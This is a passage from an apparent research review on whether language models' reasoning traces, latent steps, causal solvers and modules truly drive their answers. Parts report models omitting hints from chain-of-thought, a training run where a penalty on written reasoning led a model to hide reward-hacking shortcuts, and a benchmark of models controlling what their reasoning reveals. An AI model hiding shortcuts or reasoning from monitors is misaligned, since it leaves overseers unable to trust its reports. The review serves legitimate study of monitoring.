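| Fact-checking | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 |
| Table checking | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 |
| Code | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 |

Most of the increase from 52% to 73% in grading comes from the first measure, because training mainly taught the model to give a grade that matched its own rubric. The model got only slightly better at following edits. Of the grades that were consistent before the edit, 83% remained so afterward in the untrained model and 85% in the trained one.

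Fact-checking is a clearer warning, because accuracy rose from 63% to 92% after training but the model was no more likely to follow an edit to its checklist. The trained model's verdicts agreed with its checklists 93% of the time and were usually correct, so a person comparing the two versions would find its checklists more convincing. But among verdicts that agreed with the checklist, the share that followed an edit fell from 43% to 31%. The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, improved by 12 points on code and by 3 or less on the other tasks.

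### Reasoning in free text

Most current models that reason before answering do so in ordinary prose, called a chain of thought. Some researchers have tested it by cutting or editing the text, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Others, such as Turpin and colleagues in 2023, have added a cue to the input that should show up in the reasoning, then checked whether the reasoning mentions it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted option, which shows that the hint affected its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

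This result concerns what the text leaves out, not whether the model used the steps it did write. A hint could lead a model to write a different argument, which then leads to a different answer. The written argument would be an intermediate step, but a reader still wouldn't know why the model adopted it. Editing tests can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text is complete. A trace needs to pass both kinds of test before a reader can treat it as a full explanation.

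The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at keeping things out of their written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports results from CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the benchmark existed, scored higher than any other model, including later ones. When a model scores high, the absence of a step from its chain of thought is weaker evidence that the step didn't happen, though the score doesn't mean that the model conceals its reasoning.

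### When training penalizes the text

A reasoning trace can also become more or less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to a model released in October 2026. Google had found a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem.

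Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the run, and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept discussing shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty, rather than training in general, therefore probably made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

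The penalty did little to stop the shortcuts themselves. As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%. The unmentioned ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the behavior was becoming slightly rarer.

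The starting figure is fairly encouraging, because the model mentioned almost nine out of ten shortcuts before the penalty had taken effect. That is a much higher rate than in the hint experiments, though a shortcut that takes planning may be harder to leave out than a hint. But the experiment also shows that a developer can't measure just once how well a trace reveals the model's reasoning and assume the result will hold, because a penalty on the text lets the model improve its score by changing either what it does or what it writes.

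### Steps that are not written as words

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing anything. In latent reasoning, instead of choosing a token, the model feeds a list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input. This saves computation and may let the model carry more information from one step to the next. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces models that switch between latent steps and ordinary text, which they still need for tool calls and answers.

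A special marker starts a latent passage. From then on, a small network called HybridLink converts the final hidden state h into the next input:

next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The passage ends when the result is closer to the end marker than to any other token. The 8-billion-parameter model's replies to a set of math problems averaged 302 text tokens and 170 latent steps, compared with 596 tokens for a similar model that used only text.

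To test whether the latent steps affect the answer, Zou and colleagues altered them while the models worked on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The table gives percent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models.

| Change to the latent steps | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Replace each step with the nearest token | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Allow no latent steps, only text | 80.4 | 78.8 |
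| Shuffle the steps within each passage | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Add strong random noise | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Replace every step with the average step | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Use the steps from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

The most informative comparison is between random noise and the steps from another problem. The noise changed the numbers more, but the other problem's steps did about twice as much damage. So the effect depends on what the steps contain, not only on how far they are from normal. Many of the hybrid systems in earlier sections lack this kind of control.

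The models can also do much of the work of the latent steps in text. When the researchers allowed only text, accuracy fell by about 4 points in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, compared with about 40 points when they inserted latent steps from another problem. A test that only removed the latent steps would therefore have greatly underestimated their influence when they are present.

These tests are less precise than editing a rubric because they don't predict which new answer the model should give. Steps from another problem could lower accuracy by leading the model toward that problem's answer or by confusing it. Researchers could distinguish these effects by checking how often the model's wrong answers match the other problem's correct answer.

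The latent steps are partly readable. Zou and colleagues translate each one into the nearest token in the vocabulary, and the table shows that feeding the model these tokens instead lowers its score by only 1 or 2 points. This is less surprising given how they trained HybridLink. They took reasoning that was originally in words, marked some of it as latent, and trained the network to produce numbers close to those of the missing words. Other latent reasoning methods don't train their steps to resemble words in this way, so their translations may be much worse.

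The evidence that people can follow the translations is weaker. Zou and colleagues measured readability by how close each step was to a real token, and relevance by how many words the translation shared with its own question compared with other questions. A jumble of words from the question could score well on both measures. A stricter test would give people the translation of one latent passage and ask them to predict what the model writes next.

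They also hid the latent passages, removed the final answer and asked a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out from the visible text alone which answer the agent had given. The visible text helped at least as much as the text of ordinary agents did. This is partly by design, since a language model had reviewed the training examples and put steps back into text if the agent's decisions were hard to follow without them. The visible text may therefore be a good summary of the argument, but the experiments with altered steps show that the answer didn't come from that text alone.

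Latent reasoning may already have spread beyond research models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a September press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written reasoning. If more reasoning happens this way, the written trace could stay readable but explain less of how the model reached its answer.

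## Causal calculations handed to a formal solver

A formal solver calculates outside the model, in steps that anyone can repeat. Zhang and colleagues had mainly this sort of module in mind in 2023. A typical system works like this:

1. The model reads the question and picks out the variables, such as treatment, severity and recovery.
2. It proposes a causal graph linking them.
3. It names the quantity that the question asks for, such as the average effect of the treatment on recovery.
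4. It collects the numbers, either from the question or from a dataset.
5. The solver works out whether the graph and the numbers determine that quantity. If they do, it picks a formula and calculates the result.
6. The model puts the result into words.

Somov and colleagues' models followed edits to a checklist much more reliably once a tool applied the rule, and a solver should bring the same benefit at step 5. However, the model still performs the first four steps, and the solver doesn't check whether the graph it receives is correct.

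### Pearl's three levels

Questions that sound alike can require different calculations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts them into three levels, which *CRAwDAD* (2025) explains as seeing, doing and imagining, using coffee and exams as an example:

- **Association.** Do students who drink more coffee get higher scores? This is a question about P(score | coffee), and data alone can answer it.
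- **Intervention.** If we made students drink coffee before an exam, would their scores improve? This is a question about P(score | do(coffee)), and answering it takes a causal graph or an experiment as well as data.
- **Counterfactual.** One student drank coffee and passed. Would he have scored lower without it? This usually takes even more, because the answer depends on how coffee affects that particular student.

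A solver can sometimes get from the first level to the second with the adjustment formula. If severity is the only thing that influences both who gets a treatment and who recovers, then:

P(recovery | do(treatment = t)) = Σ_s P(recovery | treatment = t, severity = s) × P(severity = s)

We take the recovery rate at each level of severity and average the rates, weighting each by the share of all patients at that level, not the share of treated patients.

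### One table, two answers

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. It treated 500 of them.

| | Mild cases recovered | Severe cases recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 of 100 (0.9) | 200 of 400 (0.5) | 290 of 500 (0.58) |
| Untreated | 320 of 400 (0.8) | 40 of 100 (0.4) | 360 of 500 (0.72) |

The raw recovery rate was 14 percentage points lower among treated patients than untreated ones, which makes the treatment look harmful. But 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated patients.

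Suppose the model proposes a "severity-first" graph, in which severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery. The solver then adjusts for severity:

- With treatment: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- Without treatment: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

The treatment now raises the recovery rate by 0.10. It looked harmful only because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients.

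Now suppose the model proposes a "treatment-first" graph, in which the treatment makes some cases severe. If nothing else influences both treatment and recovery, the raw difference of −0.14 is the treatment's total effect. Adjusting for severity would be a mistake, because the resulting figure of 0.10 would leave out the harm the treatment does by making patients sicker. It would be only the direct effect with severity held fixed.

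A reader can check every multiplication the solver performs in either case. But whether the hospital should use the treatment depends on the direction of the arrow between severity and treatment, which the model set. Reversing that arrow tests whether the final answer follows the graph. If it does, the reported effect should change from +0.10 to −0.14.

Even the correct graph isn't enough to answer every question at the third level. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without it. The treatment might save 10% of them and harm nobody, or 50% might recover only with it and 40% only without it. Both possibilities fit the table, so the solver can't determine whether the treatment was the reason a severe patient recovered.

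### CLadder and its shortcuts

In 2023, Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a widely used test of formal causal reasoning with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions spread over the three levels. A program picks a small causal graph and some probabilities, calculates the right answer, and uses templates to turn the problem into a story. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question states the graph and the numbers, so the test measures whether a model can carry out the calculation, not whether it can choose a graph.

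Jin and colleagues also designed CausalCoT, a prompt that had the model write out the formal steps before answering. The model therefore carried out in text the steps that a solver would otherwise perform. The researchers concluded at the time that models might still be "far from reasoning reliably about causality".

Scores are much higher now. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got 71.0% of them right. When allowed to reason first, GPT-5.5 got 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5%.

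Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on superficial features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". It scored 86.8%. For CLadder's questions about average treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gave the right answer. Judging the hospital's treatment by its raw recovery rates is a similar shortcut, but it would get the sign of the effect wrong under the severity-first graph.

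They also removed the graph and the background conditions from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed numbers needed for the calculation, accuracy fell further but was still 11 to 21 points better than guessing.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Questions about correlation don't require a causal graph, so removing the graph shouldn't hurt there. On one type of counterfactual question, where causes determine their effects with certainty, the random forest did no better than guessing (48.6%), but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% with reasoning, so it wasn't using the random forest's shortcuts on those questions. Still, it seems clear that a high overall score on CLadder is poor evidence that a model used the graph.

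Clarke and colleagues also found that the GPT models they tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar yes-or-no test with abstract variable names. Surprisingly, letting the models reason first made no difference, which may be partly because the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

### When the model has to choose the analysis

Real causal questions rarely come with a graph. For *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) collected 174 questions about 139 real datasets, mostly from political science papers and textbooks. They gave GPT-5.3 each question, a description of the data and a tool for running Python code, then scored its research design separately from its calculation.

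| What they checked | Correct |
|---|---|
| General strategy | 81% |
| Variables to adjust for | 71% |
| Every part of the design | 38% |
| Estimate within the reference solution's margin of error | 83% |

The 38% figure is a harsh measure of the model's performance. In 28 of the 108 failures, all from one type of study, the model gave the effect the wrong technical name, though it usually recognized the strategy. Another 24 failures came from a single group of textbook examples, in which the model mistook an observational study for a randomized trial.

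The errors in choosing variables are more serious for a hybrid. In 42 cases, GPT-5.3 left out a variable it should have adjusted for. In 10, it adjusted for one it should not have, such as a variable that the treatment affects. One could make the same two mistakes with the hospital's data, by ignoring severity when it comes before the treatment or adjusting for it when it comes after.

The model's estimates were also right much more often than its designs, so an accurate estimate would give a user little reason to assume that the stated design was correct.

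*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models on invented worlds. A program generates a causal graph and a dataset, and a language model writes a story to match. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but the soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both. An agent reads the story and writes code to analyze the data, and it has to say so if the question it is given has no answer.

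All 12 agents recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error, which came at the next step, was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't. An effect is identifiable if the graph and unlimited data of the available kind would be enough to calculate it. Most of these unsupported claims involved instruments. In the irrigation story, the subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it affects erosion only by changing whether farmers irrigate. With an extra assumption, it can be used to calculate the effect of irrigation on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy, but that may differ from the average effect on all farms.

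GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, passing 96% of them on an exam modeled on real datasets and 90% on a harder exam. GPT-5.5 passed 81% and 69%, respectively. Some models answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly but declined to answer only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

These results are a good argument for formal solvers, because a complete algorithm exists for deciding whether a graph identifies an average effect. An agent that reads the graph correctly but misjudges what follows from it would do better to leave that decision to a solver. Getting the decision right is a larger benefit than accurate arithmetic, which an agent can already get by writing code.

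Tools can also help carry out an analysis that someone has already planned. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten simulated datasets when it had software support for causal inference. The test used an analysis plan fixed in advance, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would have chosen the right one.

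Getting the graph from a long document is much harder than from a short story. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave models 292 academic papers with the causal diagrams removed and asked them to reconstruct the diagrams. On scales from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.85 for whether its arrows had support in the paper or the original diagram, but only 0.31 for how well it captured the original diagram's arrows. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

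Omissions like these can change a solver's answer, because leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no direct effect. If the model left out the arrow from severity to treatment in the hospital example, severity would not be a confounder in the graph, so the solver would not adjust for it and would return −0.14.

### Adding knowledge instead of a solver

Another approach gives the model more information and lets it do the reasoning itself. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish "level-1" causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the weights or the prompt, from "level-2" reasoning, which can work out new causal knowledge. They argue that models are limited to level 1. These levels are unrelated to Pearl's.

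Chi and colleagues' main evidence is CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions based on news articles published after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. Claude 3 Opus scored 99% on COPA, an old and widely available test, but 69% on the harder version of CausalProbe. They attribute the drop to the new material, but the harder version also includes false cause-and-effect pairs designed to mislead, which may explain part of it.

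Chi and colleagues' remedy, G²-Reasoner, retrieves related facts from a small collection of general knowledge and adds a prompt reminding the model to look for correct causal relationships. It has no solver or graph. The abstract describes a significant improvement, but on the harder questions the method raised GPT-3.5's score only from 67.1% to 69.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 69.2% to 69.6%. In their discussion, they acknowledge that the method "cannot significantly outperform the baselines", which they attribute to the size of the collection.

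Even a much larger collection would not solve the problem with the hospital's data. A retrieved fact might help the model get the causal arrow right, but the model would still have to identify the need to adjust for severity and make the adjustment correctly.

### The "causal parrots" argument

A hybrid's solver depends on the language model for its causal graph, so hybrids are also affected if models only retrieve causal knowledge. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known version of the argument that models only retrieve it. The paper begins with a theorem that observational data can't settle causal questions in general without causal assumptions, however much data there is. This seems to imply that no amount of training data could teach a model about causes.

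Models still often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues attribute this to text containing causal facts as well as observations. A scientist might infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a model can learn it from a sentence in Wikipedia. They conjecture that a model gives the right causal answer only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. Such a model would repeat other people's causal conclusions, including false ones.

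The researchers tested this on models that are now very old. One set had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. The researchers suspected that their questions, which were already online, had ended up in GPT-4's training data, but they had no way to prove it.

Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that models were good at telling which of two variables was the cause. Zečević and colleagues replied that the models in that test saw only the variables' names, not the data, so recall could explain their success.

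The results of *CausalDS* are harder to explain this way. Its worlds are new, so no training text contained the answers, yet every agent recovered the graphs and the best one answered almost all the right-or-wrong questions. Leban and colleagues built some familiar causal pairs into the stories, but the results were stable when they swapped those pairs for others. These results contradict the conjecture that models give correct causal answers only by repeating facts from training. They are consistent with the theorem, because each story supplies the causal assumptions.

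Chou and colleagues show how to run a similar check on real data. A famous study found that a job-training program raised earnings by $1,794, a figure that a model could have memorized. The researchers renamed the columns and shifted the outcomes to change the true effect, so a model that repeated the published figure would be wrong.

A further reply is that a fact's origin doesn't affect whether it is true. Most doctors know that smoking causes cancer from reading about it, and a solver can use a causal arrow that a model memorized as long as the arrow is right. Zečević and colleagues' own definition allows for this, since it counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model answers with the right causal fact, whatever its source.

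The other reply is that the theorem is about passive observation, whereas agents can now run experiments, though not yet very well. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents had to find causes in a simulated system by experimenting. In the simpler setting, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could attribute came from how the agents designed their experiments, not from what they inferred from the results.

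A narrower version of the parrots argument still has support. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), models trained only on invented worlds where every effect was positive still predicted a positive effect 96.3% of the time when tested on worlds with negative effects. *Vernier* (2026) found that, in two Qwen models, familiar wording mattered most on intervention and counterfactual questions, the ones that require causal reasoning. So a model can reason from causal assumptions it has never seen, yet still repeat patterns learned in training when it has to supply the assumptions itself, as it does when it proposes a graph.

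### Checking a proposed graph

Data can rule out some graphs. Suppose the model had proposed a graph in which severity affects treatment and treatment affects recovery, with no direct arrow from severity to recovery. Mild and severe cases given the same treatment should then recover at the same rate. But among treated patients the rates were 0.9 and 0.5, so the graph must be wrong.

Several systems automate this kind of check. In *DMCD* (2026), a language model drafts a graph and a statistical procedure looks for arrows that seem missing or unnecessary. The model then revises the graph, although it may keep an arrow that the tests question if the evidence against it is weak. *CauScientist* (2026) is stricter and accepts a model's change only if it improves a score for how well the graph fits the data. *CauTion* (2026) lists methods without such a safeguard, in which a model's mistake can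 affect any arrow in the final graph.

*CausalProfiler* (2025) notes that the amount of data needed to test reliably for independence grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. A large graph may therefore pass these tests because the data are too sparse to reveal its errors. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) proposes tests that use unusual events instead, and proves that some of these tests can detect a broad class of wrong graphs.

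An independence test on the hospital's table can't distinguish the severity-first graph from the treatment-first one, because both have an arrow between every pair of variables and so neither implies that any two are independent. Each graph can reproduce the table exactly, so records on more patients wouldn't help.

An experiment would settle it. If the hospital assigned the treatment at random, the two graphs would predict different results:

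| | Severity-first graph | Treatment-first graph |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases, treated and untreated | 50% and 50% | 80% and 20% |
| Recovery, treated and untreated | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.58 and 0.72 |

But a trial can be expensive or unethical, and once the hospital has run one, it can read the average effect from the results without a graph.

It would be easier to ask a doctor when the hospital recorded severity. If the hospital recorded it before treatment began, the treatment can't have caused it. Zhang and colleagues expected causal modules to need this sort of conversation with users about assumptions. But expert review has problems too. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, personal bias and disagreement between experts, especially in new fields.

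*Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) instead combines the judgments of several language model "experts" and assumes that their errors are roughly independent. But models trained on much the same text are likely to share some mistakes, and a vote won't correct a mistake that most of them make.

When nobody can settle the direction of an arrow, the system can run the solver on every plausible graph and show each result with the assumption behind it. In the hospital example, the results would be +0.10 and −0.14. If every plausible graph had given a positive effect, the user could act without knowing which one was right.

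A model might also pick a graph because it leads to a particular answer. *AgentCBO* (2026), a system for choosing which interventions to try, guards against this by hiding the results of interventions from its language model. The model judges which of two variables causes the other, gives its confidence and writes down its reasoning. The system uses the direction and confidence as a starting assumption, but stores the reasoning only for people to audit. An auditor can see which judgment entered the calculation, but has only the model's own explanation of why it made that judgment.

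## Modules built to hold separate causal mechanisms

A formal solver makes the calculation readable, but the model still chooses the causal graph with weights that nobody can read. Some researchers have tried to divide the network itself into modules, hoping each would learn one causal mechanism. A mechanism is the way a variable depends on its direct causes. In the hospital example, one mechanism determines who gets the treatment and another determines who recovers. If the hospital changes its rules for giving the treatment, the treatment still works the same way. Causal theorists call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

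If each module in a network held a separate causal mechanism, a person could see which mechanism the network had used to answer a question and correct one mechanism without changing the others.

### Neural module networks

Neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, turn a sentence into a short program and run a small network for each step. To check "All the dogs are black" against a pair of pictures, the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. The "find" and "filter" modules give each candidate region of a picture a probability, so anyone can see which regions "find dogs" picked out.

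*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network's modules performed the operations they were named for. Annotators marked the correct regions for 536 examples, and the researchers compared these with the modules' outputs using the F1 score. In one example, the network correctly rejected a sentence about black dogs, but its "find" module had missed a dog because it was doing some of the filtering meant for the "filter" module.

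The module that counted objects could also bypass the earlier modules and do their work itself, because it received the picture's visual features as well as the probabilities they produced. The researchers tried simpler counting modules that received only the probabilities and the positions of the regions, or the probabilities alone.

| Version | Accuracy | Match with annotators (F1) |
|---|---|---|
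| Counting module sees visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with extra training and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The extra training taught "find" and "filter" their own tasks directly. In "red car", the hidden state for "car" already contains information about "red", so "find car" could skip cars that weren't red. Isolating the words fixed this problem. With both changes, the score was still only about half of the highest possible, 0.89. An ordinary network without modules was 71.7% accurate, so accuracy alone would hardly have shown that the first version's modules were unreliable.

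Subramanian and colleagues found a similar bypass in a network that answered questions about text. One of its modules, "extract-answer", could take an answer straight from the passage. Removing it made the other modules' outputs more accurate but lowered the answers' F1 score from 63.5 to 60.8. In another version, training some modules on their intermediate outputs improved those outputs without making the answers worse, so readable steps don't always make a system less accurate.

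### Letting training divide the work

The designers of neural module networks decide in advance what each module should do. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, investigated whether training could find the right division by itself. They invented tasks with 2 to 32 known rules and gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules. In the simplest tasks, rule *c* combines two numbers:

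y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

The input indicates which rule applies. The network gives each module a weight p and outputs the weighted sum of the modules' outputs. In a perfect division, each rule has its own module, with a weight of 1 when that rule applies and 0 otherwise.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. Those built with a perfect division of rules among modules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Models that had to learn the division didn't find it, often even when only the rule's label determined each module's weight. Some modules handled several rules while others went almost unused, and this got worse with more rules. The modular networks still did slightly better than undivided ones, so better performance was not evidence of a clean division.

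*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) similarly found that modules in small networks took on separate functions only when there was extreme separation between their connections.

### Independent modules in a language model

Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, applied the idea to LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their system has two specialized modules and a router that groups similar inputs and sends each group to one of them. A third module processes every input and is meant to learn what the groups have in common. To keep it separate from the specialized modules, training penalizes the mutual information between their hidden states:

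I(A, B) = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This is zero only when knowing A reveals nothing about B.

Gendron and colleagues used two sets of puzzles, each written both in ordinary language and in symbols. On ACRE, which requires working out a causal mechanism from a few examples, the full system scored 65.3% in ordinary language and 95.0% in symbols. An undivided LLaMA2 trained on the same data scored 83.2% and 89.1%. The third module by itself scored higher than LLaMA2 in both formats, at 89.1% and 92.1%. Results on RAVEN, a set of pattern puzzles, were also mixed. The researchers trained each system only once per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

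The router sent ordinary language to one module and symbols to the other. This division is poorly suited to separating causal mechanisms, because the same kind of puzzle has the same mechanism in both formats. The penalty can't correct this, since two modules can be statistically independent without either matching a mechanism in the world. Gendron and colleagues leave open whether their modules represent "the correct causal mechanisms of the problem".

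### Experts in larger models

Many larger language models instead use modules to save computation. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks only a few of them to run for each token. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. They chose groups of 16 experts that the router used unusually often for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish, then disabled one group at a time.

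Only the Arabic group passed the strictest test, which required disabling a group to do at least three times as much damage to its own subject as to any related one. Without that group, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell about sixfold in Arabic and by about a third in English. Disabling the mathematics group also seemed to harm general reasoning, though the samples were small. How often the router used a group for a subject did not reliably predict whether disabling it would harm only that subject.

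A single expert can still have a clear effect. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9% in a prompt about a patient diagnosed with a serious condition. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialize in narrow operations, such as completing rare chemical terms. But *RouterInterp* (2026) found that the features predicting when a typical expert would run fell into about 11 groups. An expert can therefore affect an answer without having one job that a person could name. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that routing shouldn't be expected to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

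### A library of typed slots

Xun (2026) added such an objective in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*. Xun trained transformers with 22.6 million and 125 million parameters on invented worlds. A small set of causal equations defined each world, so a program could calculate the correct answer to any question about an intervention.

Each transformer has a library of slots, 600 in the larger model and 200 in the smaller one. A slot contains a list of causal arrows, signs and some numerical parameters. Each slot is reserved for one type of evidence, such as evidence about how variables are related or the sign of an effect. A small network called the gating head routes evidence to the slots. In the supervised models, training rewarded the gating head for identifying the type of evidence. The control models had the same architecture but were trained without this reward.

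Xun measured the mutual information between slots and evidence types, then subtracted the amount expected by chance. In the main test of the larger model, the supervised versions scored between 0.10 and 0.13 nats (a nat is a unit of information), while the controls scored between 0.05 and 0.08. Supervision therefore made the slots correspond more closely to evidence types, but the correspondence was far from complete. If the six types were equally common, a slot that always revealed the type would score about 1.79 nats.

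With the library, the model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary transformer of similar size. Its prediction error was at most 0.0082 nats higher, so the typical probability of the correct token was less than 1% lower. Both models also correctly answered all 50 questions on a test of Simpson's paradox, where a trend in the overall data reverses within each group, as in the hospital's records. The ordinary transformer has no slots, so a model can answer these questions without them.

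### Edits that did not reach the answer

Xun then edited the slots' causal content. Flipping a sign that means one variable raises another should make a model that reasons from the slot predict a decrease. All 150 edits took effect in the library, but the model's numerical answers changed by at most 0.0002. In a further test of the larger model, with 150 edits in each of three training runs, no answer changed by more than 0.0000034.

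The library worked perfectly as a data store. Xun could undo every edit exactly, even after stacking 20 of them, and the edits had no side effects. Side effects are usually difficult to avoid when editing a model, but they are easy to avoid if the edited part doesn't influence the answers.

An auditor can find a wrong sign in the library, correct it and confirm that the correction was saved, but the model will still give the same wrong answer because it doesn't use the sign. The organized routing shows only which slot receives the evidence, not whether the model uses the sign. Xun therefore describes the library as a "typed routing index" and doesn't claim that editing it changes the model's behavior.

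Xun offers an explanation but labels it speculation. Discrete codes may work well as addresses, but connecting them directly to every output could add noise to training. A transformer might therefore learn to use the codes for routing and compute the answer in its ordinary weights. If so, forcing the answer to depend on the codes should make training less stable, which researchers could test. Xun also cites Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact in a model doesn't predict where editing will work.

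A simpler explanation is that the model didn't need the codes, since an ordinary transformer did equally well. *Evidence-Type Competition*, an earlier paper by Xun, suggests that the answers might have come from the prompt instead. In that paper, small transformers often copied the direction of an effect from misleading observations in the prompt, and erasing those observations let them use the experimental results that were also there. If the model with slots also takes the direction from the prompt, flipping a sign in the library doesn't change the information it uses to answer.

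### Did the codes have a path to the answer?

Xun attributes the separation to training, arguing that the architecture allowed the library to influence the answer. The transformer receives representations that have passed through the library, and the library is the only place where someone can edit the model's causal content. But this doesn't establish that the arrows and signs reach the answer, because a slot could pass on its learned numbers without its sign. Rounding errors can also produce changes of about a few millionths, so the result is consistent with the arrows and signs having no path to the answer.

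At least part of the library does have a path. Xun adjusted a slot's parameters in up to 50 small training steps to produce a particular answer. In the smaller model, this change scored 0.855, where 1 presumably means the full intended change, but the score was only 0.124 on variants that Xun hadn't used for the adjustment. The larger model averaged 0.217 on such variants, below the minimum of 0.30 that Xun had set in advance. The adjustment seems to have taught the model one answer without changing the mechanism behind it.

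A positive control would help explain why the structural edits failed. Researchers could build a version of the network whose answer is known to depend on the signs, then flip the signs in the same way. If the answers changed, the path would work, and training would probably be why the original model ignored it. If they didn't change, the original result would be little evidence of what training does.

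The study has one author, uses only synthetic data and tests one architecture, at sizes far smaller than today's leading models. Nobody appears to have published a replication, or an attempt to train the model so that its answers depend on its slots. The experiment shows that a model can contain readable causal structure that doesn't affect its answers, but not how often this happens.

### Making the answer depend on a module

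The closest work on a remedy uses a different system, a 6.9-million-parameter language model that He and Wu (2026) built in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* One module reads only who holds each object, and another reads only where each person is. The second module needs a message from the first to answer "Where is the football?"

Their test replaces this message with one from another input. Suppose the original input puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The new message comes from an input in which Bill has the football in the kitchen. The answer then reveals what the second module does with the new message:

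| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Passes on an answer already in the message | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

Across four trained models, the answer matched the third row in 97.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. Neither input would normally produce that answer, so the second module must have used both the message and its own records.

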